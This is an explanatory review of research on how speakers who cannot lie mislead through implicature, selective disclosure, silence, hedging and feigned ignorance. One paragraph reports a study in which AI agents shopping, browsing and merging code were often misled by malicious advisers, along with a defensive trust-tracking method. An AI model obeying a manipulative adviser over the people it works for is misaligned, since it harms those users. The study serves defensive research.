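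In the first experiment, with 195 participants, having a partner roughly doubled the odds of choosing the hidden card. The partner made more difference for "some" than for ad hoc implicatures, possibly because the hidden card could have shown anything, which made it hard to guess what else the partner might have said. A second experiment, with 110 participants, covered only the symbols, so that people could see how many there were. The odds were again about twice as high with a partner, but there was no significant difference between the two kinds of implicature.

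Porrini and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the partners' knowledge or their helpfulness mattered, because the partners were supposed to be both informed and helpful. Separating the two factors would require at least two other partners, such as a helpful one who had seen only one card and an informed one who didn't care whether the participant won.

Another possible explanation is that people pay more attention when they think someone is communicating with them. Porrini and colleagues reject it because more attention should have affected both kinds of implicature equally, and their first experiment found a difference between the two. But their second experiment found no such difference, and they suspect that the design of the cards caused the earlier one.

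### "Some people hated your poem"

A speaker can also hold back information out of kindness. Bonnefon, Feeney and Villejoubert (2009), in *When some is actually all*, asked 53 students to imagine that the five other members of their poetry club had discussed one of their poems, or that a cooking club had discussed one of their recipes. In the scenario, a member told them "Some people loved your poem" or "Some people hated your poem". After the good news, 83 percent said it was not possible that everyone loved it, but only 58 percent ruled out that everyone hated it after the bad news.

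Perhaps the students didn't care whether everyone hated the poem, because hearing that some people did was enough to make them put it away. To test this explanation, Bonnefon and colleagues asked 120 other students about a chili or a group trip. The students rated, from 1 to 10, how likely someone was to say "some" if she knew that all six people had loved or hated it. When the listener had cooked the chili or organised the trip, the average rating was 4.1 for "loved" and 5.6 for "hated". When strangers were responsible and the listener was only deciding whether to recommend it, the ratings were 3.9 and 4.3. The explanation can't account for the larger gap when the listener was responsible, because knowing that some people hated the chili should be enough for the listener to decide in either case. But the evidence is not strong, since the interaction was borderline (p = .05).

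In a third experiment, 50 students judged it inaccurate and dishonest to say "some" when the speaker knew that all six people had loved or hated something. But they rated its kindness at 7.3 out of 10 on average when the news was bad, compared with 3.7 when it was good. This helps explain why people hesitate to infer "not all" from bad news, since they know that a considerate person might say "some" whether or not everyone hated the thing.

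Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that people are less likely to draw the inference when it concerns something hurtful. Mazzarella, Trouche and colleagues (2018), in *Believing What You're Told*, argue that people usually draw it but then doubt it. They repeated the experiment with a story in which Denise tells you how six people reacted to your speech. In their second study, they added that she had spoken to all six about it. The table shows the percentage of participants who thought it possible that everyone had loved or hated the poem, recipe or speech.

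| Study | After "some people hated" | After "some people loved" |
|---|---|---|
| Bonnefon and colleagues, 2009 | 42 | 17 |
| Bonnefon, De Neys and Feeney, 2011 | 55 | 27 |
| Mazzarella and colleagues, Study 1 | 45 | 32 |
| Mazzarella and colleagues, Study 2 | 45 | 12.5 |

The disagreement is partly about response times. In *Processing scalar inferences in face-threatening contexts*, Bonnefon, De Neys and Feeney (2011) found that bad news encourages people to read "some" as "some and possibly all", but makes this reading slower and harder to reach. They had timed Denise's statement and the question that followed it together, whereas Mazzarella and colleagues timed the two separately. In their second study, people who thought that everyone might have hated the speech took no longer to read her statement than those who ruled this out (2.8 seconds against 3.1), but they took longer over the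 question (5.6 against 4.6). After good news, the corresponding times for the question were 4.4 and 4.6 seconds.

Mazzarella and colleagues attribute the extra second to deciding whether to believe Denise. The evidence is suggestive but not strong. The interaction between the type of news and the answer was not significant in their analysis of the question times (p = .08), though a separate analysis that used the times to predict people's answers did find an interaction (p = .03). Slow answers could also come from people who first considered "not all" when they read the question. The exam stories support the same interpretation more directly, because their participants said what they thought the speaker meant.

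The last two rows of the table also bear on the question that Porrini's experiments left open. When the story made clear that Denise had spoken to everyone, far fewer people thought that everyone might have loved the speech, but just as many thought that everyone might have hated it. This fits the standard recipe, because knowing that Denise is well informed doesn't justify inferring "not all" if she may have been too kind to say "all". But the two studies used different participants, and Mazzarella and colleagues also changed what you say to Denise. In the first study you tell her you are thinking of giving the speech again, and in the second you say you would like to know how the audience reacted. So her knowledge may explain only part of the change.

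## A model of speakers who want to persuade, tested in a contest with sticks

An opponent in a card game and a friend who is sparing your feelings both choose their words partly for the effect on you. The RSA speaker who described Laura's letters chooses words only for how well they would inform a listener. The equations therefore need another term to describe someone like Paul, who will have to pay for Maria's leaking windows.

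Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, added one. Their speaker has a goal, g, which is what he wants the listener to believe whether or not it is true:

U(w; s, g) = ln Literal(s | w) + β × ln Literal(g | w)

The part before the plus sign is the original utility, and the part after it rewards words that make a literal listener believe g. The weight β controls how much the speaker cares about persuading. When β is zero, he is the original helpful speaker. He won't say anything false however large β is, just as Laura wouldn't.

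The listener uses Bayes' rule as before. If she isn't sure what kind of speaker she is dealing with, she averages over the kinds, t, according to how likely she thinks each one is:

Listener(s | w) ∝ P(s) × Σₜ P(t) × Speaker(w | s, t)

Silva, Cummins and Franke (2020), in *Modeling manipulative language use*, had proposed a similar speaker, with a weight that runs from purely informative to purely argumentative. When they fitted the model to people's descriptions, some people were more manipulative than it predicted. *What guides utterance choice in argumentative language use?* compares several measures of how strongly a sentence supports a speaker's case, using participants who had a case to argue. The most popular measure failed to capture some of their choices, though the models did much better than a baseline. These results support the general idea of a speaker with two aims more than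 they support any particular formula for it.

### Three windows and two interested speakers

Suppose that Maria has three windows, and that Paul has inspected them all and won't lie. Before he answers, any number of leaking windows from zero to three is equally likely, and α is 1. Maria has asked him directly, so he can't stay silent and has to say "none", "some" or "all". If all three windows leaked, a helpful Paul would say "some" a quarter of the time, so the chance that all three leak, given that he said "some", would be 1/9, as it was for the letters.

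But Paul wants Maria to believe that not all of them leaked. If they all did, saying "all" would reveal what he wants to hide, so he always says "some". Because he says "some" whenever it is true, Maria learns nothing from his not saying "all", and the chance of three leaks goes back to the literal listener's 1/3.

In the equations, any β above zero has this effect. That is unrealistic, since someone with little at stake would sometimes admit the truth. It happens because a literal listener who heard "all" would assign zero probability to what Paul wants believed, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, which multiplying by a positive β doesn't change. The model gives more sensible, intermediate results when Maria is uncertain about Paul. If she thinks he is equally likely to be helpful or to want "not all" believed, the chance that he would say "some" about three leaks is 5/8, and the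 chance of three leaks after "some" is 5/21, or about 0.24. Hearing "some" also raises her estimate of the chance that he has an agenda from 0.50 to 0.57.

Now suppose the inspector is a glazier who hopes to replace every window. He won't lie either, and he reports that some of them leaked. If all had leaked, he would have said so, because it would have helped him sell more windows. So Maria can be certain that at least one stayed dry.

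| Who says "some" | How often he would say it if all three leaked | Chance that all three leaked |
|---|---|---|
| A helpful speaker | 1/4 | 1/9 |
| A speaker who wants "not all" believed | Always | 1/3 |
| Either of these, with even odds | 5/8 | 5/21 |
| A speaker who wants "all" believed | Never | 0 |

The last row assumes that the glazier always makes the strongest case he can. If α and β were both 1, he would say "some" about three leaks one time in ten, and a listener who heard "some" would put the chance of three leaks at 1/21.

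When the speaker's interests conflict with hers, Maria should therefore doubt the implicature "not all" if it suits him, and trust it more than usual if it goes against his interests. Cummins and Franke (2021) make the same point more generally in *Rational Interpretation of Numerical Quantity in Argumentative Contexts*. A listener can't assume that a speaker with an agenda would have volunteered a more informative statement, but she can infer that any statement that would have helped his case more is probably false.

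They illustrate this with a spoof car advertisement by the writer Bill Bryson. The advertiser boasts that the car beat one rival for handling, another for mileage and a third for repair costs. Bryson concludes that the car must have lost to all the other competitors in each category, because otherwise the advertiser would have mentioned them.

The poem experiments fit this pattern too. A kind friend would like you to believe that everyone loved your poem, so "some people loved it" is an admission, like the glazier's. "Some people hated it" is more like Paul's report, and participants in all four studies were less ready to infer "not all" from it. But none of the comparisons included a speaker who didn't care how you felt, so we can't tell from them whether kindness strengthened one inference, weakened the other, or both.

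### The stick contest

Lawyers can be in the glazier's position. If a prosecutor calls only one witness, whose evidence is circumstantial, the jurors may become more inclined to think the defendant is innocent. Psychologists call it the weak evidence effect when weak support for a claim lowers people's belief in it. One explanation is that jurors expect a prosecutor to present her best evidence, and conclude that she has nothing better.

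Barnett and colleagues tested this with sticks rather than a court case, because people may disagree about how strong the evidence in a case is and have their own views about crime. Two contestants can see five sticks, each between one and nine inches long. A judge who can't see the sticks has to decide whether their average length is more or less than five inches. One contestant wins $10 if the judge chooses "longer", and the other wins $10 if the judge chooses "shorter". Each contestant shows the judge one stick. They can't invent a stick, so they can mislead the judge only by choosing which one to show.

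Suppose that all lengths are equally likely and that the contestant who wants "longer" goes first. The table shows how much the judge's assumptions affect the chance, in percent, that the average is more than five inches. Before seeing a stick, the judge should put this chance at 50%.

| Stick shown | If the contestant picked it at random | If it is the longest of the five |
|---|---|---|
| 6 inches | 58 | 4 |
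| 7 inches | 66 | 29 |
| 8 inches | 73 | 59 |
| 9 inches | 80 | 80 |

A six-inch stick is longer than five inches, so it is mild evidence for "longer" if the contestant picked it at random. But if it is the longest of the five, the other four are all six inches or shorter, and they average more than 4.75 inches, as "longer" requires, only one time in 24. The model's persuasive speaker falls between picking at random and always showing the longest stick. As β grows, more sticks count against the contestant who shows them.

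Barnett and colleagues recruited 804 people online, of whom 723 completed the task and passed the attention checks. Participants first saw an example set of sticks measuring 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9 inches, and said which stick each contestant would show. They then acted as the judge, saw one stick from a new set, and gave their opinion on a slider from 0 to 100. A score of 50 meant they favoured neither side, and higher scores favoured the contestant who had shown the stick.

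The weak evidence effect appeared among the 485 participants who had expected contestants to show their strongest stick. When the stick was only an inch from the midpoint, their average score was 34.7. The other 238 had expected a weaker stick, and their average was 50.1, which shows no such effect. The difference was significant (p < .001), and so was the interaction between participants' expectations and the strength of the evidence. An earlier version with 708 participants gave similar results, with an average of 37.5 among those who expected the strongest stick.

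The gap between the groups is better evidence than the low score itself. People who took a six-inch stick at face value should have scored about 58, not 50, and the researchers had to lower their model's predictions by about 13 points to match the answers. Part of the drop below 50 may therefore reflect how people used the slider, but that can't easily explain why the drop was so much larger in one group.

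However, participants' own expectations determined which group they were in, so the people who expected weaker sticks may simply have been less careful in both tasks. Barnett and colleagues checked whether participants' later answers about the sticks were consistent, and found little difference between the groups (97 and 96 percent passed the basic check). A remaining problem is that everyone had to think about which stick a contestant would choose before acting as the judge. The researchers say they aren't claiming that people reason this way spontaneously.

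They also compared their model with older ones in which the judge doesn't reason about the speaker's choices. Instead, she compares the evidence with a reference point and adjusts her belief up or down. If the reference point is five inches, a six-inch stick can never count against the contestant. If it is higher, perhaps because the judge expects a certain minimum of evidence, the stick can count against him even in these models. The table gives each model's score on a measure that penalises flexibility, where lower is better.

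| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Adjustment from a neutral reference point | 57.7 |
| Adjustment from a fitted reference point | −13.3 |
| RSA, the same for everyone | −13.3 |
| RSA, depending on which stick the participant expected | −16.4 |

The RSA model came out ahead only when it used what participants had said about the contestants. Otherwise, it tied with a model that doesn't represent the speaker. Even when it led, its margin was small relative to the standard errors, which were more than nine points for each score. Barnett and colleagues also accept that a reference-point model could let the reference point depend on the source. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that expectations about the speaker matter, but little evidence for these particular equations.

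Economists have studied similar choices. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in which an informed sender tried to influence a receiver with verifiable evidence from a larger pool. They designed it to separate the effects of selecting evidence from those of concealing it. The results confirmed the main qualitative predictions of their theory.

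### Advice from people who earn a commission

Barnett's contestants care only about winning, but most people who give advice care at least a little about the person they are advising. Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, represent this with a benevolence weight, λ, between 0 and 1:

Joint reward = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × speaker's reward

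Their speaker considers what the listener will do as well as what she will believe, and tends to choose statements that lead to actions with a high joint reward. The listener infers from his advice how good the action is for her, averaging over his possible motives. If she knows that he is selfish and earns a large commission, those facts fully explain his advice, so she learns nothing from it about the product. In simulations, a listener who thought the speaker was entirely selfish ignored what he said.

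Oktar and colleagues tested the model with 77 people, who imagined that a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner had recommended a credit card. The recommender received either no referral bonus or one of $10, $100 or $1,000. Participants were more trusting of people they considered more altruistic, and more sceptical when a bonus was involved. When a stranger made the recommendation, ratings of the card could fall below the neutral point. The simulated listener's ratings never did, because the simulations didn't include the possibility that an action might harm her.

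*Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025), a later paper by the same researchers, extends the experiment to houses and medical prescriptions. Each of the 626 participants rated all 16 combinations of four advisers and four incentives in one of the three settings. The average ratings correlated with the model's predictions at .94 or higher in each setting. As the model predicts, incentives mattered less when the adviser cared about the participant.

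A much simpler rule, subtracting the size of the adviser's incentive from his benevolence, explained 31.9 percent of the variation in people's ratings, compared with 31.7 percent for the full model. The full model was better at predicting how much a larger bonus would change people's minds, but this experiment gives little reason to think people were doing anything more complicated than subtraction.

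So the researchers ran a second experiment, with 555 people, in which the adviser and the listener would gain together. The credit-card company split the referral bonus equally between them, for example, and drug companies paid doctors according to their past success in treating patients. This time, a larger incentive made people trust the advice more. The model's correlation with the average ratings was .96 in every setting, while the subtraction rule's correlations were negative (−.59, −.21 and −.49).

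A rule that added the incentive instead of subtracting it would have worked in this experiment, and people may simply switch between the two rules. To switch, they would have to recognise whose interests were aligned. The researchers explained the arrangement, asked participants whether the adviser's reward would benefit them, corrected their answers and explained it again, but still excluded 83 people for not understanding it. The results show that people can use information about incentives sensibly once they have it, but not that they would work out the incentives for themselves.

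These experiments also test whether people believe advice, not what they infer from a weak word. Applied to Maria's windows, they suggest that people who know about the bill have a reasonable idea of how likely Paul is to be helpful.

### When the listener has to guess the motive

The main objection to this approach is that its listeners know the speaker's incentives. Barnett and colleagues told participants how each contestant could win money, and the credit-card stories stated the bonus. Outside the laboratory, people who want to mislead you usually try to hide what they stand to gain.

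*The Tiglath Pileser principle and models of persuasion* (2026) sets out the difficulty formally. If a listener knows which claims a speaker would make in which circumstances, she can infer from his claim which facts might have led him to make it. When Paul says "some", one, two or three windows may have leaked, but when the glazier says it, only one or two can have. A listener who doesn't know the speaker's goal doesn't know which set of possibilities applies, and speakers may benefit from keeping her uncertain.

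One reply is that people's roles often reveal their goals. Most buyers know what a salesman wants. Zheng, Li and Beaver (2026), in *Strategic Dialogue Assessment*, studied courtroom cross-examinations partly because each person's role shows which side they are on. In one example, a flight attendant is asked whether she falsified an incident report, and she replies that a colleague once corrected one. Her answer implies that she didn't falsify hers, but a listener who understands the situation won't readily trust that implication. Zheng and colleagues note that RSA models don't require speakers to be cooperative, although researchers have mostly applied them to speakers who are.

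Another reply is that the equations can describe a listener who is unsure what the speaker wants. If Maria knows that the inspector has something to gain, but thinks he is equally likely to want "all" or "not all" believed, she puts the chance of three leaks after "some" at 0.20. She can still infer "not all", though less confidently than from a helpful speaker. But even if she reasons perfectly, she will be misled if she starts out too trusting. If she gives him only a one in twenty chance of wanting "not all" believed, and otherwise takes him to be helpful, she puts the chance of three leaks at about 0.13, hardly more than the 0.11 for a speaker she fully trusts.

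Maria could also learn about Paul's motives from experience. Scontras and colleagues describe work in which a model can infer a speaker's goals from the true state and his words, just as it can infer the state from his words and goals. Suppose Maria starts out thinking Paul is equally likely to be helpful or to have an agenda, then discovers that all three windows leaked. A helpful speaker would have said "some" only a quarter of the time, so the chance that Paul had an agenda rises to 0.80. But she had to see the windows to learn this, so it helps her only with his next report.

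In an appendix, Barnett and colleagues also describe a contestant who knows the judge is trying to work out how biased he is. If looking biased would count against him, he may avoid his strongest stick to seem neutral. Some participants who expected a weaker stick may have had this in mind, and a model that allowed for such reasoning fitted the answers slightly better (−18.3 against −16.4).

Cheng and Hsiaw (2023), in *Bayesian Doublespeak*, show that experience may not be enough even in the long run. In their model, the receiver knows neither the facts nor what kind of sender she has. A sender who wants her to act wrongly can send the messages that a good sender would have sent if the facts had been different. Receivers can then still disagree about the facts after an unlimited number of messages. Unlike Paul, this sender can lie, so the result doesn't directly apply to speakers who mislead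 by saying only true things.

In *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*, Fang, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic about cases where speakers don't lie. They simulated one listener who assumes that speakers want to inform her and another who allows that they may be biased. The trusting listener learned quickly from cooperative speakers but was easy to persuade. The vigilant listener recovered the truth more accurately, even from speakers who only wanted to persuade, because she considered what else they could have said. However, she needed more evidence to reach a conclusion, which is a real disadvantage if most speakers are honest.

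Software can make a similar trade-off. *Under the Influence* (2026) tested AI agents that received good or bad advice while shopping online, navigating websites and merging code. Bad advice often misled the agents, even though they could judge the value of the recommended action when asked separately. The researchers therefore built a system that keeps a running estimate of the adviser's usefulness, based on separate judgments of each recommendation. If the estimate is 0.5 and the next recommendation scores −0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, the estimate falls to about 0.44. The system raised the agents' success rate by an average of 36 percentage points when advisers were malicious, but lowered it by 17 points when they were benevolent.

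A listener can use this method without anyone revealing the adviser's motives, but she must be able to judge the advice independently. Maria can't do that because she is abroad. Listeners are less able to test a speaker this way the more they depend on him for the facts.

There is also evidence that people fall short of the reasoning these models describe. Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2026), in *When a helpful bias is unhelpful*, asked people to guess the size and position of a rectangle from clues given by providers with different intentions, and found limits in how well people reason about clues that are random or deliberately misleading. Listeners who have to guess a speaker's motives may rely on whether the speaker is on their side. Dolan (2026), in *Republicans and Democrats process the implied meanings of Trump and Harris differently*, reports a study in which people were more likely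 to pick up what a politician implied if they shared the politician's party.

A listener who knows what a speaker wants must still judge how skilfully he will pursue it. Cummins and Franke suggest that she should become more confident of his conclusion only if his argument is better than any he could probably have made if the conclusion were false. They looked at how British universities publicised their results from a 2014 national research assessment, and found that the universities had selected favourable figures, but often not the most persuasive ones available. A reader who assumed that each university had made its best case would therefore have underestimated many of them. A listener could make the same mistake about the glazier's "some", since he may have left out the worst window because he didn't think to mention it.

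## Silence, hedging and pretended ignorance by speakers who may not lie

Paul had to tell Maria something, because she had asked him a direct question. Many speakers can instead keep quiet or say they aren't sure, and both options look attractive to someone who has something to hide and can't risk a lie. But in 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that silence should not help a seller who can't lie, if buyers know he is informed. Buyers will treat his silence as bad news, so almost every seller will do better to speak.

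### How silence unravels

Suppose that used cars have ratings from 1 to 5, all equally common. Each seller has a certificate of his car's rating, which he can show or withhold but can't forge. Buyers pay a price equal to the rating they expect the car to have.

If every seller kept quiet, buyers would pay 3, the average. Sellers of cars rated 4 or 5 would then get more by showing their certificates. Once they do, only cars rated 1, 2 and 3 are sold without one, so the price of these cars falls to 2. The seller of a 3 then shows his certificate too, the price falls to 1.5, and the seller of a 2 does the same. Buyers now know that any car without a certificate is a 1. Economists call this unravelling.

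Buyers pay silent sellers the average value of their cars, so the seller of the best of those cars gains by revealing its rating, unless the cars are all equally bad. Smith gives a general proof in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*. The buyers' reasoning resembles the derivation of "not all" because they assume that the seller knows the rating and would have revealed a good one.

The argument also assumes that speaking costs nothing. If showing a certificate cost 0.75, the seller of a car worth 2 would keep quiet, because showing it would leave him with 1.25 instead of 1.5. Buyers could then no longer infer from a seller's silence that he has the worst car.

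Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the prediction in a laboratory game. A sender with private information chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver then acted on what the sender had or hadn't revealed. Senders disclosed favourable information but withheld unfavourable information. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information.

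The participants also stated their beliefs about each other. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act. Those expectations were accurate on average, and senders kept quiet because they correctly expected to gain by it. Receivers also acted in line with their stated beliefs, so their mistake was mainly about what silence meant. In the car example, if buyers keep paying 2 for a car without a certificate, the seller of a car worth 1 gains by hiding its certificate and has no reason to stop.

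The condition about feedback limits the result, because people may learn to distrust silence if they keep finding out what it concealed. But the result is more worrying for people who get little or no feedback, such as someone who buys a used car every ten years or a listener who never discovers the truth.

Later experiments suggest that the kind of information also matters. Farina and Leccese (2025) found that senders disclosed more unfavourable information when they could report on two attributes rather than one. Perhaps a car seller who reports on the engine but not the brakes draws attention to the brakes.

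Senders can also disclose something true but vague, as when a speaker who knows that all the windows leaked says "Some of the windows leaked." In an experiment reported in *Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2021), senders profited from vague messages by fooling the receivers who thought less strategically. Messages were easier to interpret when they had to be precise, but fewer types of sender then disclosed, so a rule against vagueness can push some speakers into silence.

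### When the seller might not know

The accounting researcher Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that silence is harder to interpret if the seller may have nothing to reveal. Jung and Kwon developed the idea for company managers in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988). When a manager says nothing, investors can't tell whether he is uninformed or is hiding bad news. The result is partial disclosure, in which managers reveal only good news.

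To see how much this helps a seller, suppose quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. The seller knows the quality with probability p, and otherwise knows no more than the buyers. A seller who doesn't know the quality can't disclose anything, so he is silent.

1. An informed seller discloses if his quality is higher than the price he would get by staying silent. There is therefore a threshold, t, below which informed sellers keep quiet, and t is equal to that price.
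2. Two groups of sellers are silent. The uninformed make up a share 1 − p of all sellers, and their average quality is 1/2. Informed sellers below the threshold make up a share pt, and their average quality is t/2.
3. The price after silence is the average over both groups: [(1 − p)/2 + pt²/2] / [(1 − p) + pt].
4. Setting this equal to t and simplifying gives pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0.
5. The positive solution is t = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)).

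The chance that a silent seller is hiding something works out as 1 − √(1 − p).

| Chance that the seller is informed | Threshold, and price after silence | Chance that a silent seller is hiding something |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.49 | 5% |
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 29% |
| 0.90 | 0.24 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90% |
| 1 | 0 | – |

At p = 1, the threshold is zero and the original unravelling returns. But if only 99 sellers in 100 are informed, a seller with worthless goods can get 0.09 for them by keeping quiet, even though buyers are 90 percent sure that he is hiding something.

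Buyers lose nothing on average, because the price they pay after silence matches the average value of silent sellers' goods. But honest sellers who don't know their quality lose money to sellers who are concealing theirs. If half of all sellers are informed, the uninformed sellers' goods are worth 0.5 on average but sell for only 0.41, while the concealers' goods are worth 0.21 on average and also sell for 0.41. Sellers can profit from pretending not to know because buyers can't lower the price for them without also lowering it for sellers who really don't know.

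Buyers can't solve the problem by being more suspicious, either. Smith notes Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer's result that the buyers' estimate after silence is already as low as any pattern of concealment could justify. A buyer who took every silent seller to be uninformed would do much worse. He would pay 0.5, so every informed seller whose goods were worth less would keep quiet. With p at 0.9, the goods he bought from silent sellers would be worth only 0.30 on average.

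Laura's listeners were right to allow for her ignorance when she had left a letter unopened. In the disclosure model, an informed speaker can exploit the same allowance, and his success depends on whether his ignorance is believable. Smith suggests that the model suits drug companies, because outsiders don't know when clinical trial results will arrive. He doubts that it suits earnings forecasts, since a firm must have some useful information about its future earnings.

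The model also leaves out reasons to be frank. Managers often announce bad news, and Smith cites a study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma which found that models of voluntary disclosure can't explain how often managers do this. Managers may want a reputation for openness, or fear a lawsuit if they withhold bad news. A seller who will never meet his buyers again has less reason to worry about either.

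### Asking what the speaker knows

Dye's argument also requires that an uninformed seller cannot credibly say he is uninformed. If sellers could say "I don't know", and the rule against lying covered this too, every uninformed seller would say it, because buyers would believe him and pay 0.5. Only sellers with something to hide would stay silent, and unravelling would start again.

A listener who trusts a speaker not to lie can learn a lot by asking what he knows. Suppose Paul tells Maria that some of the windows leaked, and she thinks he would mislead her but not lie to her. She can't tell from his answer whether he checked every window, so she should ask him. A plain yes or no would settle it. If he says yes, she can then ask whether any were dry.

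A speaker who must not lie can still avoid a plain answer. "As far as I know", "possibly" and "I don't recall" all give a listener reason to doubt that the speaker is well informed, and so block the epistemic step to "not all". They also commit the speaker to less. If Paul says, "Some of them leaked, as far as I know," and Maria comes home and finds that all of them did, he can reply that he never claimed to have checked them all.

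These phrases don't all commit him to the same thing. "I don't recall whether the bathroom window leaked" is about his memory and is false if he remembers. But "as far as I know, some of them leaked" can be literally true even if he knows that all of them did. "Possibly" works like "some", since whatever is certain is also possible. A well-informed speaker can therefore use a hedge to make the listener believe that he doesn't know (a false ignorance inference) without saying anything false.

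A hedge is honest when the speaker really has the doubt it suggests, and misleading when he uses it to seem less well informed than he is. Some cases fall in between. If Paul stayed downstairs to avoid having to report on the bedrooms, he can honestly say that he doesn't know about them, but Maria will be wrong if she assumes that he tried to find out.

Speakers also feign uncertainty to be polite. Lorson, Cummins and Rohde give the example of a valuer who is certain that a painting is nearly worthless but tells its owner, "I believe that your painting isn't worth much." This does no harm if the owner recognises the tact, but an owner who takes "believe" at face value might pay for a second opinion.

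### When speakers say "know" instead of "believe"

In *Strategic Use of (Un)certainty Expressions*, Lorson, Cummins and Rohde (2021) found that people playing a game about an art theft hedged less with someone who was not on their side than with someone who was. Participants played a detective who briefed a colleague about one suspect and interrogated another. In one exchange, the colleague or the suspect said that the suspect's finances had been all right. The participant had evidence to the contrary, either a bank statement or a friend's remark, and completed a sentence such as "I ___ that you were in need of money." At the end, participants rated from 0 to 100 how certain each piece of evidence made them.

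In the second experiment, 83 participants could choose "know" or "believe", or write something else. They used "know" for stronger evidence, with an average rating of 83 against 65 for "believe". Their choice also depended on the listener. For evidence of average strength, the statistical model estimated the chance of choosing "know" over "believe" at about 0.45 in the interrogation and 0.31 in the briefing.

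Lorson and colleagues lean towards the explanation that detectives exaggerate their certainty to pressure a suspect. They acknowledge that participants may instead have toned down their claims to be polite to the colleague. The experiment had no neutral listener for comparison, so it can't separate the two explanations. It also excludes the 19 percent of answers that used neither verb, which were often given when the evidence was weak and bluffing would be most obvious.

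What the speaker has to gain would explain the direction of the effect. A detective benefits from seeming to know more than she does, while a suspect, or someone selling a bad car, may benefit from seeming to know less. To correct for strategic hedging, a listener therefore has to know which impression would suit the speaker, just as Maria had to know whether the window inspector wanted her to believe "all" or "not all". The listener also has to allow for careless wording. Participants often chose "believe" when their evidence was stronger than in some cases where they had chosen "know", so a single "believe" is weak evidence that the speaker has doubts.

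Lorson and colleagues describe research in which speakers hedged more when the news was worse for the listener, although the events were equally likely. Listeners may allow for this tact, but the evidence is mixed. In a 2006 study by Bonnefon and Villejoubert, people judged severe outcomes to be more likely than the speaker's words conveyed. But in a 2016 study by Holtgraves and Perdew, listeners thought a car was less likely to need a new transmission, a severe problem, than a new battery, a mild one. This may be because they knew that batteries fail more often.

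### A false "I don't know" and a chosen silence

Alempaki, Burdea and Read describe a manager whose employee has asked for a promotion. The board has already refused, but the manager doesn't want the employee to leave. He could lie and say the board is considering the request favourably. He could say he doesn't know what the board intends. He could also say that promotions will be discussed at the next meeting, which is true but won't help this employee, or he could change the subject.

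If the manager says he doesn't know, he is lying, because he does. Alempaki, Burdea and Read (2021), in *Deceptive Communication*, call this an evasive lie, since it is about the speaker's knowledge and not the fact the listener cares about. It is safer than lying about the board's decision, because the employee will eventually learn that the board refused but may never learn when the manager found out. Changing the subject isn't a lie, because it makes no claim. The same goes for silence, unless the two people have agreed on what silence will mean, as when someone says, "If you don't hear from me, the flight is on time."

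A speaker who may not lie can still deceive by staying silent, if the listener ends up believing something false, such as that the speaker has nothing to tell. Someone who says "my lips are sealed" withholds information but doesn't mislead the listener. Alempaki and colleagues count a message as deceptive if the speaker could have sent another that would have brought the listener closer to the truth. That seems too broad, because it would count the game-show host who openly gives incomplete hints as deceptive.

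To find out which methods people would use, Alempaki and colleagues ran three experiments with 3,615 participants in total. The sender in their game hoped that the receiver would guess "red", while the receiver earned more for guessing correctly. The colour came from a wheel with 20 segments:

| | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Sender can see the colour | 6 | 8 |
| Colour hidden from the sender | 5 | 1 |

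Senders had a choice only when they saw blue. They could tell the truth or use one alternative, which depended on their group: "The segment is RED", "I don't know the colour of the segment", "The segment was more likely to be RED than BLUE", or silence. The last three groups were in a simple form of Dye's situation. The computer sent the same message whenever the colour was hidden, so a sender who had seen blue could pass for one who had seen nothing.

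Senders deceived about half the time overall. They chose silence (p = .031) and the partial truth (p = .010) more often than other senders chose the direct lie. But they did not choose "I don't know" significantly more often than the direct lie (p = .195), which fits the idea that people dislike saying false things even when nobody can catch them. The evidence for that idea is limited because the three evasions didn't differ significantly from each other before adjustment. Senders chose "I don't know" significantly less often than the other two only after the researchers adjusted for how often each sender thought others would deceive. The researchers asked for that estimate after the choice, when people who had just deceived someone might want to believe that most others would do the same.

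In a separate survey, 201 people rated the direct lie as the most deceptive, followed by pretended ignorance, the partial truth and silence.

The receivers guessed red most often after the direct lie. With other factors held constant, they were about 23 percentage points less likely to guess red after "I don't know", 13 points less likely after the partial truth and 25 points less likely after silence. Alempaki and colleagues conclude that people take messages at face value, and note that receivers expected about the same amount of deception in every group.

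But receivers had a reason to treat the messages differently, given the colors on the wheel. Suppose that 60 percent of senders who see blue deceive, roughly the share that senders estimated. "The segment is RED" is then true 56 percent of the time, because senders say it for the six visible red segments and for 60 percent of the eight visible blue ones. After an evasive message, the segment is red only 46 percent of the time. A receiver who worked this out would guess red in the first case and blue in the second, so receivers who guessed this way were not necessarily naive.

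The difference between the evasions is better evidence. Receivers already knew that the wheel had more red segments than blue ones, so "more likely to be RED than BLUE" should have been about as informative as silence or "I don't know". Yet they guessed red more often after this true statement than after either of the other two evasions (both p < .001). A false "I don't know" was no more persuasive than silence (p = .77).

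### Catching someone who pretends not to know

The prospect of exposure may discourage deceptive silence. In their second experiment, Alempaki and colleagues warned senders that receivers would later learn whether the colour had been visible. Deceptive silence fell from 54 percent in the first experiment to 45 percent (p = .025). The other three kinds of deception became slightly less common, but none of these changes was individually significant. The researchers ran this experiment seven weeks after the first, so the comparison isn't properly randomised. Receivers had no way to punish a sender, so the drop reflects only how senders felt about being found out.

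In *Plausible Deniability and Cooperation in Trust Games*, Gillies and Rigdon studied a player who knew how his choices affected his partner's earnings, while his partner didn't know that he knew. Players exploited the fact that a selfish choice could seem unwitting.

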